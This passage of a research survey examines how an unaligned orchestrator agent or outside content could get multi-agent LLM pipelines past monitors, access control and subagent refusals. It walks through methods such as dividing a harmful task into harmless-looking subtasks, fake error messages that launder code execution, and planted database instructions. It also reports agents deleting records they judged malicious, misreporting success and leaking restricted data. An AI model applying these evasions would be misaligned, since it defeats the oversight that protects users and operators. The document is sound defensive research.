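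Their Proposition 1 is that if some active chain of grants permits a sink and outsiders can observe that sink, the monitor permits an execution that delivers any secret at all through it.

The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces only its text with the secret. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on the text, so it permits the new message too, and an outsider reads the secret.

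In plan B, the company has put one label, "contract", on everything in the contracts, including delivery dates and prices. The publisher needs the right to post text with that label, or it could not post the dates. The monitor then has this to go on:

| | Honest review | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Publisher | Publisher |
| Purpose | Supplier review | Supplier review |
| Operation | Post | Post |
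| Label | Contract | Contract |
| Sink | Portal | Portal |
| Chain of grants | User, orchestrator, publisher | User, orchestrator, publisher |
| Text (the monitor ignores this) | Delivery dates | Delivery dates and prices |

The monitor can permit both requests or refuse both, but if it refuses both, there is no supplier review. Giving the monitor a memory of earlier steps would help in the purchasing case but not here, because the honest review and plan B consist of the same actions in the same order: reading the contracts, writing a summary, and posting it.

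The result depends on two conditions, and a company can try to remove either. First, outsiders must be able to see the sink, so posting to an internal page would not leak the prices to competitors. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, every leak that got past their monitor went through a legitimate sink that outsiders could see. Second, the secret must be able to carry the same labels as the harmless text. This happens in plan B because the labels are coarse, but it would also happen with precise labels if an agent could remove one from the text it sends.

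### Finer labels and content checks

With separate labels for prices and delivery dates, the monitor could refuse to post a summary that contains prices. But the formatter is a language model, and once it has read a whole contract, nothing outside the model can reliably tell which of its words depend on the prices. A cautious system therefore puts both labels on everything the formatter writes, and blocks the honest summary along with the dishonest one. One solution is for the document service to release only the delivery dates. The closure confirms that this works, because with "get delivery dates" in place of t, neither rule applies and the three subagents never reach f. Another solution is declassification, in which an authorised person or a trusted program examines the finished summary and decides whether to release it.

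A monitor can also read the text before it goes out. Such a monitor falls outside Proposition 1, but it has to judge the text. The output monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues tried stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions. An unaligned orchestrator could also have the secret disguised. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter that reads only the output cannot separate permitted texts from forbidden ones if the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output and the recipient may know how to reverse it. Real models are less flexible than the proof assumes, and a content check would still catch prices written out plainly.

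Subagents can pool what they have seen, too. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave each of several agents a harmless table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. An attacking agent questioned them one by one and tried to combine the answers into something private. It started with a correct plan for doing so, which makes the test close to a worst case. Across 119 scenarios, some of them harmless:

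| Defence | Sensitive queries blocked | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | 31–39% on two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner is after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents pool their query histories, and any one can block | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Pooling gave nearly the same protection as guessing at the questioner's aims, with less loss of useful work. If the orchestrator is unaligned, though, the history would have to reach the subagents by a route the orchestrator does not control, because otherwise it could leave out whatever would reveal the plan.

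### Limits on combinations of rights

A company can also forbid combinations of actions directly. Banks did this long before AI, and Brewer and Nash formalised the banks' practice in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* in 1989. In their example, a market analyst may read the files of any one oil company, but after that cannot open a competitor's files. Access depends on what the analyst has already read, so the system has to keep a record of it.

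Two details of their model carry over to agents. First, the limit has to apply to the human user across every program they run, because otherwise the analyst could open the competitor's files with a different program. The equivalent in a pipeline is to count everything an orchestrator's subagents do as one history, since separate limits on the reader and the publisher would each cover only half of plan B. Second, one analyst could copy secrets into a shared file for another to read, so Brewer and Nash restricted writing as well as reading.

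*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the idea to delegated work with a list of pairs of actions that must not both occur in one session. Each delegation can add pairs to the list but cannot remove any. Muruaga tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, by inserting the harmful call directly into the agent's run, so that the model's resistance played no part. The success rate for data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains, while success on the legitimate tasks dropped by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. Muruaga's proof that no prohibited outcome can occur assumes that the list is complete, as the closure also must.

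For the supplier review, banning the obvious pair of actions, reading contracts and posting to the portal, would also block the review itself. A ban can block plan B and still allow the legitimate review only if "read prices" and "read delivery dates" are different actions, so this remedy also depends on splitting up the contract data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is coarser and needs no list. Within a session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The rule defends against prompt injection by keeping hostile text away from an agent that could do damage. If the contracts are trustworthy, the supplier review has only the last two properties, so an unaligned orchestrator could carry out plan B without breaking the rule.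 Meta warns that the rule is not enough against other threats, such as excessive privileges.

Separation of duties splits a sensitive job so that no single party can finish it. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, one agent can build a program and another can run it, but the builder cannot. Adding agents does not by itself separate duties. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, looked for the smallest groups that could bring about each of 599 outcomes in three coding tools, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. Many of the agents that these tools launched could do on their own whatever the main agent could, so they shared its authority and did not act as a check on it.

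Plan B needs more than one subagent, but the orchestrator directs them all, so requiring several of them to take part adds no protection. At least one required participant has to be outside the orchestrator's control, such as a person who approves each posting. That person also needs enough information to recognize a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separates violations that are evident from a single request, such as a payment to a banned recipient, from those that can be recognized only from earlier events. Highlighting the recipient is enough to catch the banned payment. In plan B, the approver already knows that the summary is going to the portal, but needs to see that some of its figures are confidential prices from the contracts.

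## Experiments on whether safe subagents refuse a divided task

The proofs about combined steps establish that a subagent can lack the information it would need to refuse, but experiments are needed to measure how often real models go ahead in that position. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model with extensive safety training, caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when it worked as a subagent under an orchestrator running GPT-5.

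### Harmless instructions, harmful results

Every OS-Blind task starts with an instruction that contains nothing objectionable, and the harm comes from what the agent encounters or does while carrying it out. In 159 tasks the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site posing as a login page. In the other 141 the agent's own action causes the harm, such as forwarding a document containing passwords to an outsider. A task counts as harmful only if something concrete happens, so the agent must submit personal information to the phishing page, not just visit it. GPT-4o judged most of the tasks using expert-written notes on each one, and its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on the two systems where Ding and colleagues compared them.

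The multi-agent system was CoAct-1, in which the subagent operates the screen. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of tasks in which the harmful outcome occurred.

| System | Danger in the environment | Damage from the agent's own action | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 orchestrator, Sonnet subagent | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Sonnet orchestrator, Sonnet subagent | 93.1% | 87.9% | 90.7% |

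Careless planning by GPT-5 probably doesn't explain these results, because Sonnet did almost as badly when another copy of Sonnet directed it (last row). The rate rose most on tasks where it had been lower when Sonnet worked alone. It went from 42.1% to 89.5% on fraud and forgery tasks, but fell slightly on fake pop-up windows, which had fooled Sonnet 94% of the time when it worked alone.

The timing of refusals helps explain this. When Sonnet worked alone, nearly all its refusals came at the first step. In CoAct-1, nearly all refusals came from the orchestrator before it had delegated anything, and the Sonnet subagent rarely refused at any point. An unaligned orchestrator would not make those early refusals.

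However, the experiment involved no malicious party. The orchestrator, GPT-5, was working on the user's request and had no reason to word its subtasks to get past a filter. A hostile orchestrator might do more damage, but Ding and colleagues did not test one.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Sonnet alone had 15 steps per task, while CoAct-1 had up to five rounds of five steps, so some of the extra harm may come from having more steps to finish the task. A task also counted as harmful if any one of its three runs was harmful. That rule gives 48.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus working alone, but only 89 of the 300 tasks (30%) were harmful in all three runs. The models tested also date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

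### Why the subagent stopped refusing

Ding and colleagues suspected that the subtasks hid whatever had made Sonnet wary of the original instruction. They took 43 tasks that Sonnet alone had consistently refused at the first step but that CoAct-1 had attempted in all three runs, and tested Sonnet alone on them again. It caused harm on 27.9% of the tasks when given the user's original instruction and on 79.1% when given all the orchestrator's subtasks joined into one sequence. The first figure is not zero because Sonnet's refusals vary from run to run.

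In a third version, Sonnet inferred the user's likely goal from the joined subtasks and the opening screenshot, then wrote it as a single instruction. When Sonnet worked from that instruction, the rate was 86.1%. The subtasks lacked whatever had triggered the refusals, and Sonnet could not recover it.

In the second version, Sonnet had the complete list of steps and still went ahead, so the problem was not only that a subagent sees one piece at a time. Ding and colleagues conclude that the subtasks obscure the user's intent. A model may also treat detailed steps as already decided and stop checking for reasons to refuse. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The increase from 27.9% to 79.1% applies only to these 43 tasks, which Ding and colleagues chose because dividing them had changed the result.

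A second test varied the size of the pieces, using 80 tasks that had caused harm in at least one earlier CoAct-1 run. The subagent had 20 steps in total each time.

| Most steps per subtask | Orchestrator's turns | Tasks the orchestrator refused | Tasks the subagent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

When GPT-5 had to delegate the whole job as one subtask, it had to write out the full plan, and it refused three times as many tasks as when it delegated the smallest pieces. It also sometimes replaced a harmful step with a safe one or stopped before anything irreversible. That is a good reason for an honest orchestrator to delegate in large pieces. But an unaligned orchestrator won't refuse its own plan, so the subagent's refusals, shown in the last column, matter more. The subagent refused one or two of the 80 tasks, however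 much of the job it received.

### Plans that are harmful from the start

Unlike OS-Blind, where the users meant no harm, an earlier experiment divided tasks that had harmful goals from the start. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked models to write programs that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually complied but rarely produced a program that met both requirements. When Claude did the difficult, harmless part and Llama did the easy, harmful part, they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, compared with 0% for Claude alone, 2% for Llama alone, and about 3% for Llama when it split the job and did both parts. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked, and no security professionals checked its judgments.

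Claude's refusal training did not help here because no harmful request reached Claude. Llama did receive one and complied. The 43% therefore applies to a team in which one member was willing to do the harmful part, which is an easier target than a pipeline where every subagent has a working safety filter. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) covers the harder case, in which every part looks harmless. It found that leading agents refused most harmful tasks when they saw them whole, but refused far fewer of the parts.

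An attacker doesn't need to divide a harmful task if subagents accept it whole. Many still did in November 2025, according to *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which tested teams of four agents built for work in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. It ran 300 attacks of six types on teams using models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In some attacks, the user's request contained an added harmful instruction or a false claim that someone in authority had approved it. In others, one or more agents in the team acted for the attacker.

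In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, added harmful instructions succeeded in just over 80% of cases, averaged across ten models. No model's team refused more than 6% of them. False claims of authority succeeded in 78% of cases, and no team refused more than 8%. In one logged case, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious and then deleted them.

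A single compromised agent succeeded in 44% of cases, but compromised agents that had to act together succeeded in only 4%. No team refused any of the joint attacks. The agents tried to carry them out and usually failed, in several cases because one agent did its part and the other did not. The low success rate is therefore not evidence of safety, and more capable models would presumably fail less often.

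Kavathekar and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a single point of failure, but their six attack types do not include a compromised orchestrator. The models they used are also old by now. The lasting lesson is that a low attack success rate can come from refusal or from incompetence, and only refusal is likely to persist after an upgrade to a better model.

### Teams with no adversary

Subagents can also break rules when no one is attacking. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, gave agents 210 ordinary tasks, each with rules on which tools and records every agent could use and what it could tell the others. Logs outside the agents' control recorded what they did. On a scale where 1 means no violations, single agents scored 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for records, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63.

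On an average task, more than half of the agents in a team broke a rule. They usually wrote to the right colleagues (0.84) but shared information they should have withheld (0.58).

Some of these were probably honest mistakes, because Liu and colleagues did not show the agents the scoring rules. Teams also take more actions than single agents, and violations rise with the number of actions. Even so, the finding is evidence against relying on subagents' own judgement to stop plan A, the payroll request, because agents that could reach a record outside their task often used it even when no hostile orchestrator asked them to.

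Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why agents in teams let problems pass. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to be less likely to step in when someone else could. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. Every agent in a team ran the same Claude model.

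Programs built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, and the other four models dropped by 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

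Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of the three less often than single agents. Averaged across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, and adjusting statistically for these three behaviours shrank the gap to 4 points. This evidence is correlational, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Still, many of the programmers treated the program's overall safety as outside their assignment, even though they shared a workspace and could have run the whole program at any time.

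Several plausible remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. One programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file, and the manager wrote the document for everyone before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

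But in that design, the manager appoints the lead and writes the document. An unaligned orchestrator in the manager's place could appoint a lead and then deceive it, or write a document that left out the relevant danger. A variant from another of their experiments, on consulting proposals, looks more robust because the ethics lead sat outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with such a lead scored better on ethics than a single agent. All the agents were cooperative, so we can only guess how the arrangement would fare against a hostile orchestrator.

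Hiding the orchestrator from its subagents might also affect how careful they are, but the evidence is thin. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 simulations with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a hidden coordinator that edited their messages, and some had neither. When the agents had lengthy ethical instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator scored almost one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader on an index of "dissociation". The index combines the share of messages that agents wrote as private monologue with counts of certain keywords, so its relation to caution is unclear.

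Fukui also asked the groups to review a software specification with three planted errors, a task that gave the agents nothing to refuse. Keyword scoring indicated that every group found at least one error, whatever the group's structure. But the same scoring produced hits in all 60 runs where the specification had no planted errors, so this result is weak evidence that the groups found the errors. Fukui registered the study after collecting part of the data but before analysing it.

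### Newer models

Models have changed a lot since Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the latest models in November 2026 on 600 computer tasks in which every screen is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows the temperature of the hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water that hot.

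Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol in five configurations, and these models completed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. Other general-purpose models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, did so in 17.5% to 91.6%. The low rates partly reflect inactivity, since three of the five Claude and GPT configurations finished only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching safe tasks. GPT-6.1-sol on a low-effort setting did best overall, completing the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and finishing 83.6% of the safe tasks.

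So the best late-2026 models can often put two facts together and stop, at least when one agent sees both. Zhou and colleagues tested only single agents, and when the work is divided, no single agent sees both facts. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested recent models with forged records. Claude Opus 5 was fooled in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, in 75 when it relied on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and in none when its subagent was also Opus 5. A company that uses weaker subagents to save money may lose much of the safety it pays for in the orchestrator.

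Each of these late-2026 experiments used either an honest orchestrator or no orchestrator, so they don't measure how often a subagent running Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1-sol would refuse its part of a plan that a hostile orchestrator had carefully divided.

### How much a subagent should see

Even when the orchestrator is honest, the evidence is mixed on whether showing all subagents the whole plan, including what division would hide, leads them to refuse. Sonnet saw the complete list of subtasks in the 43-task test and went ahead anyway. The programmers in the sepsis experiment could inspect everything but often didn't. In SEAM, agents opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs where the task led to it. One DeepSeek model wrote out the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the booking in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

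When Zhou and colleagues added one sentence to the user's instruction warning of the danger, the general-purpose models that had done badly caused harm in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. The same sentence stopped them far less often when the agent read it on screen in a colleague's email. Models therefore seem to take the user's instruction most seriously, and subagents commonly receive an orchestrator's messages as if a user had written them, so an unaligned orchestrator's messages would carry the same weight. Zhou and colleagues tested warnings, so it is unknown whether false reassurance works equally well, but a hostile orchestrator would leave the warnings out.

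Asking the orchestrator to explain itself more fully does not defend against an orchestrator that lies, because the orchestrator would also write the plan. In the supplier review, it could tell the publisher that the finance director had approved the summary for release, including the prices. The publisher would have no way to check a longer description, and a plausible story could make a suspicious request look better than it would with no explanation.

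As with the pooled query histories in the previous section, the context has to reach subagents by a route the orchestrator does not control. The software that runs the pipeline could attach the user's original request and a record of the tool calls so far to every subtask. The reader subagent would then see a request for payroll in a job about supplier contracts. The publisher subagent would see that the text contained prices as well as the delivery dates the user had asked for.

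This seems to be the most promising version of the idea, but none of these experiments tested it properly. Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet either the original instruction or something derived from the subtasks, never both together. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, a 2026 study of models that work with images, comes closer. Showing the original request and image again just before the model's final decision reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. This modest gain came in tests where the original request was itself harmful. In the supplier review, the request is innocent, so the subagent would have to notice a mismatch between the request and its subtask. If the operator is behind the harmful plan, the attached request may also be false.

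The operator can also put a standing safety instruction in each subagent's configuration, where the orchestrator cannot change it. Ding and colleagues tested such an instruction on single agents, using 50 tasks on which Claude 4.5 Opus had caused harm in every run. The instruction cut the rate of harm from 100% to 50% for Opus, but only from 98% to 84% for Sonnet.

More context gives subagents more information to leak, and Liu and colleagues found that agents were already poor at keeping information from each other. If a pipeline sends the full contracts to every subagent, any subagent that outside content later hijacks could leak them too. A list of the files a summary came from exposes much less than the files themselves, and may be enough for the publisher to ask whether the figures are meant for outsiders. Subagents with more context may also stop more often when nothing is wrong. Claude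 Opus 5 halted on 23.8% to 32.5% of the safe tasks in SEAM.

A refusal also achieves little if the orchestrator decides what happens next. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes an orchestrator that had to consult two subagents about setting up a backup. It gave the one that returned the risky response permission to write files and run commands, and limited the other to read-only work. That orchestrator made a bad choice, but an unaligned one could deliberately keep asking subagents until one agreed. If each subagent refused a step 90% of the time, independently of the others, an orchestrator that tried five would find a willing one 41% of the time. Copies of the same model would probably give matching answers more often than independent subagents, which would lower the figure. One refusal can stop the plan only if it goes to software or a person outside the orchestrator's control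 that can block the step for every other subagent.

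## Experiments on pipelines hijacked by outside content

Most experiments on hijacked pipelines start with an uncompromised orchestrator and let an attacker take control through a web page, file or database entry. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, in which malicious web pages got pipelines to run an attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. The paper named this technique control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next.

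### How a report becomes an order

Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, such as the text of a web page, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which subagent to call. It receives both data and metadata as text, often in the same message, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata.

In the simplest version, a user asks to see the contents of a file. The orchestrator sends a file agent to read it, and the file contains a fake error message saying that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file agent returns this message as its result. The orchestrator mistakes it for a real error and asks a code agent to run the file.

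The attacker has no right to run code on the user's computer, but the code agent does. The request reaches the code agent from the orchestrator and looks like a step in the user's task. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the request and class it as a confused deputy attack. It fits the definition used here if whoever wrote the file counts as the caller.

The experiments covered three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, although CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. The tests of each combination used three fake errors and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each. The malicious code would have given the attacker remote control of the machine, but a modified code agent recorded the attempt to run the code instead of executing it.

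| Framework and orchestrator | Range across models | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 33–88% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 38–98% | 64% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 60–100% | 58% |
| CrewAI, default | 43–62% | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 2–90% | 45% |

The 100% rate is for GPT-4o-mini with agents in a fixed order. The average given in that row is wrong, because it is lower than the rate for any of the four models. Plain averages of the published rates run from about 49% to 77%, so the headline range is probably too low.

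The systems ran the same code much less often when the user openly asked them to. GPT-4o never ran it and refused 72% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini ran it in 6% of cases. The Gemini models never refused and ran it in about 40% of cases. Older prompt injections, which are instructions to drop the current task and do something else, succeeded in at most 1% of runs. The fake error seems to work because it makes running the code look like part of the orchestrator's task.

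Refusals by subagents did not always help. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. Triedman and colleagues give these as examples and do not say how common such runs were. Still, the examples show an honest orchestrator working around a refusal, as one would fear an unaligned orchestrator might.

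A model can also express doubt about a claim and still act on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 executed tool calls, the model wrote in the same response that the claim behind the call was forged. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped after detecting a forgery.

### Replications and newer models

The attack also works outside those three frameworks. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reproduces it in Google's Agent Development Kit, in demonstrations that don't include success rates. In one demonstration, a security check covers everything the web agent reads, but the attack gets past it by arriving in the link that the user supplies. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports success in 17 of 20 scenarios on two popular applications, one for financial trading and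 one for research, with up to ten attempts to refine each attack.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when one agent gives another a harmful instruction, the step that matters most for an unaligned orchestrator. Of the 18 models tested, 17 installed malware when the instruction came directly from a user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The last result is alarming, but only one model complied with another agent and not with a user. The models dated from mid-2025 and had command-line access, and most had no effective filter to bypass.

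*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, August 2026) compares single agents with teams using the same tasks, tools and browser. In the attack closest to Triedman's, a shop's checkout page shows an error and a forum post recommends a "fix" that uploads the user's login session to the attacker. The other attack in the table uses a fake Amazon login page. Each figure covers 36 runs, a third of them with extra safety instructions and a third with a planning step.

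| Model | Fake fix: single agent | Fake fix: team | Fake login: single agent | Fake login: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 11% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 100% | 92% |

When a single agent resisted well, dividing the work among several agents removed most of that resistance, partly because context was lost. In the checkout attack, the file agent saves the session data but no longer has that context when it is asked to upload the file, so the upload looks like routine file handling. GPT-5.2 was the exception, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the GPT teams failed to carry out the attack mostly when a subagent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool.

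The user's request in the checkout test also told the agents to look for fixes online and apply them, which made the attack easier. The extra safety instructions cut the success rate to zero for the Sonnet 4.6 team but barely changed it for the GPT-5.2 team. All four models are older than the Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol tested in SEAM.

### Leaks that pass access control

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary access control stops most of these attacks. In its pipeline, an orchestrator directs a database agent and an email-sending agent. The database has a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers, and the database agent can open the private table only when the current user is authorized to see it.

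The attacker can't read the private numbers but can plant text in the public table. Later, a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department an employee works in. The database agent reads the planted text along with the answer, fetches the private numbers and tells the orchestrator to have them emailed to an outside address. The orchestrator passes the instruction to the email agent, which sends them.

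Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times and counted a leak only if the right data reached the right address. When the attacker did not know the layout of the database, GPT-4.1-mini leaked about once in every 7 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini did not leak in these runs. Every query in the test exposed the model to the planted text, which would not be true in a real company.

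However, Sonnet 4 occasionally leaked the numbers when the planted instruction was to copy them into the public table instead of emailing them. The pipeline also leaked once in 6 to 16 queries when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the subagents. GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker model, had paraphrased the planted instruction, which removed whatever would have led Sonnet 4 to recognize it as an attack.

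Access control failed because it checked the user's permissions, and the user was allowed to see the private table. The root grant covered everything that user could open, although the question required only one column of the public table. A grant limited to the question would have blocked access to the private table, whatever the database agent had read. Naik and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how capabilities work. An unaligned orchestrator could exploit their pipeline even more easily, since it could wait for a privileged user and request the private table directly.

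### Labels that win trust

Outside attackers can also influence which agents the orchestrator trusts. Agent software often shows the orchestrator a label for each subagent, such as its model name. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when such labels are editable text without cryptographic protection, an attacker can use them to impersonate a trusted agent.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the September 2026 study with the risky backup, measured the effect of these labels. Each of its 1,890 benchmark tasks has four subagents, one with a hidden risky goal. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so harm can occur only if it authorises a subagent. Eight models served as orchestrators in up to three software environments, giving 27,826 valid runs.

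The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when labels correctly stated whether subagents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels had less effect on what was done, raising the share of tasks governed by the risky response only from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the study's worked examples, the models behind the subagents changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

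The study's most quoted figure is that when another subagent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on it in an average of 72.0% of runs. Such contradictions were uncommon. The study counts 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, under 3% of all runs. Consulting all four subagents did not fix the problem. When all four responded and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

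Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three environments, perhaps because a verified label is more persuasive. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores, but final harm still rose slightly in two environments. Labels don't matter for an unaligned orchestrator, because it has no mistaken trust to correct.

### Does the evidence apply to an unaligned orchestrator?

When an attack goes through the orchestrator, two things have to happen:

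P(harm) = P(orchestrator adopts the plan) × P(subagents carry it out, given that it does)

An unaligned orchestrator has already adopted the plan, so only the last term matters, which is the chance that the subagents comply. That term can't be smaller than the product. If Magentic-One pipelines ran the attacker's code in 58% of attempts, then their subagents complied at least 58% of the time once the orchestrator had been fooled. On this reading, the hijacking results give a lower bound on compliance for similar plans on the same systems, but not for pipelines with better filters.

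In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to the case of interest by corrupting the planning agent. They added an attacker's instruction either to the planner's first input or to its message to the executing agent. With GPT-5-mini planning and GPT-5-nano executing, harmful actions followed in 82.0% of cases when the instruction went to the planner and 60.6% when it went to the executor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the figures were 88.6% and 85.4%. *FlowSteer* (2026) also attacks the planning stage, using only the user's prompt to bias how the orchestrator divides the work and assigns roles.

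However, Dong and colleagues' two teams also carried out about 84% of harmful tasks when a user asked for them directly. Their executors filtered very little, so the experiment is weak evidence about subagents that would refuse. It is also a poor test of planners that pursue their own aims and word their requests to avoid refusal, because its planners were obeying inserted instructions.

The evidence is more likely to carry over for defences than for attack rates. If a reference monitor at the tool boundary, between the agents and the services they use, blocks emails to unknown addresses, it blocks them whether the cause is a planted instruction, a mistake or malice. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, writing that their guarantees "do not depend on telling those causes apart".

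Researchers at Redpanda designed a monitor, based on the company's own product, that checks each call an agent makes against rules set by the data's owner. It removes forbidden records and fields from the reply before the agent receives it. They tested it with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business services. In the main comparison, the share of runs that exposed protected data or made a forbidden change fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some of the work done without the monitor had broken the rules.

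Other designers are similarly pessimistic about the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) assumes the model may be fully cooperating with the attacker and checks the code it writes before running it. Tran-Truong and colleagues let any agent propose any action after reading hostile content. Their guarantee relies on trusted software to write the root grant and on the data services to label their own data, rather than on the planner. If those conditions hold, the proof holds even if the orchestrator was hostile from the start.

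So a defence that blocks forbidden actions should transfer. But the monitor receives the same call whatever caused it, so it cannot tell plan A from a real payroll job if the reader's rules allow both. Millstone and colleagues' monitor applies the rules of the agent making the call, and they note that it does not secure messages between agents. An orchestrator could therefore send each request to the subagent with the loosest rules. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes subagents as generally carrying out an orchestrator's instructions without independent verification, so the subagent is unlikely to catch this either.

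A hijack also differs in timing from an attack by an unaligned orchestrator. It begins when an agent reads the hostile content, so anything the orchestrator planned before then is sound. Some defences rely on this, including CaMeL, which fixes the plan before any outside content comes in. But an unaligned orchestrator can write a harmful plan at the first step, and these defences would then protect that plan from later interference.

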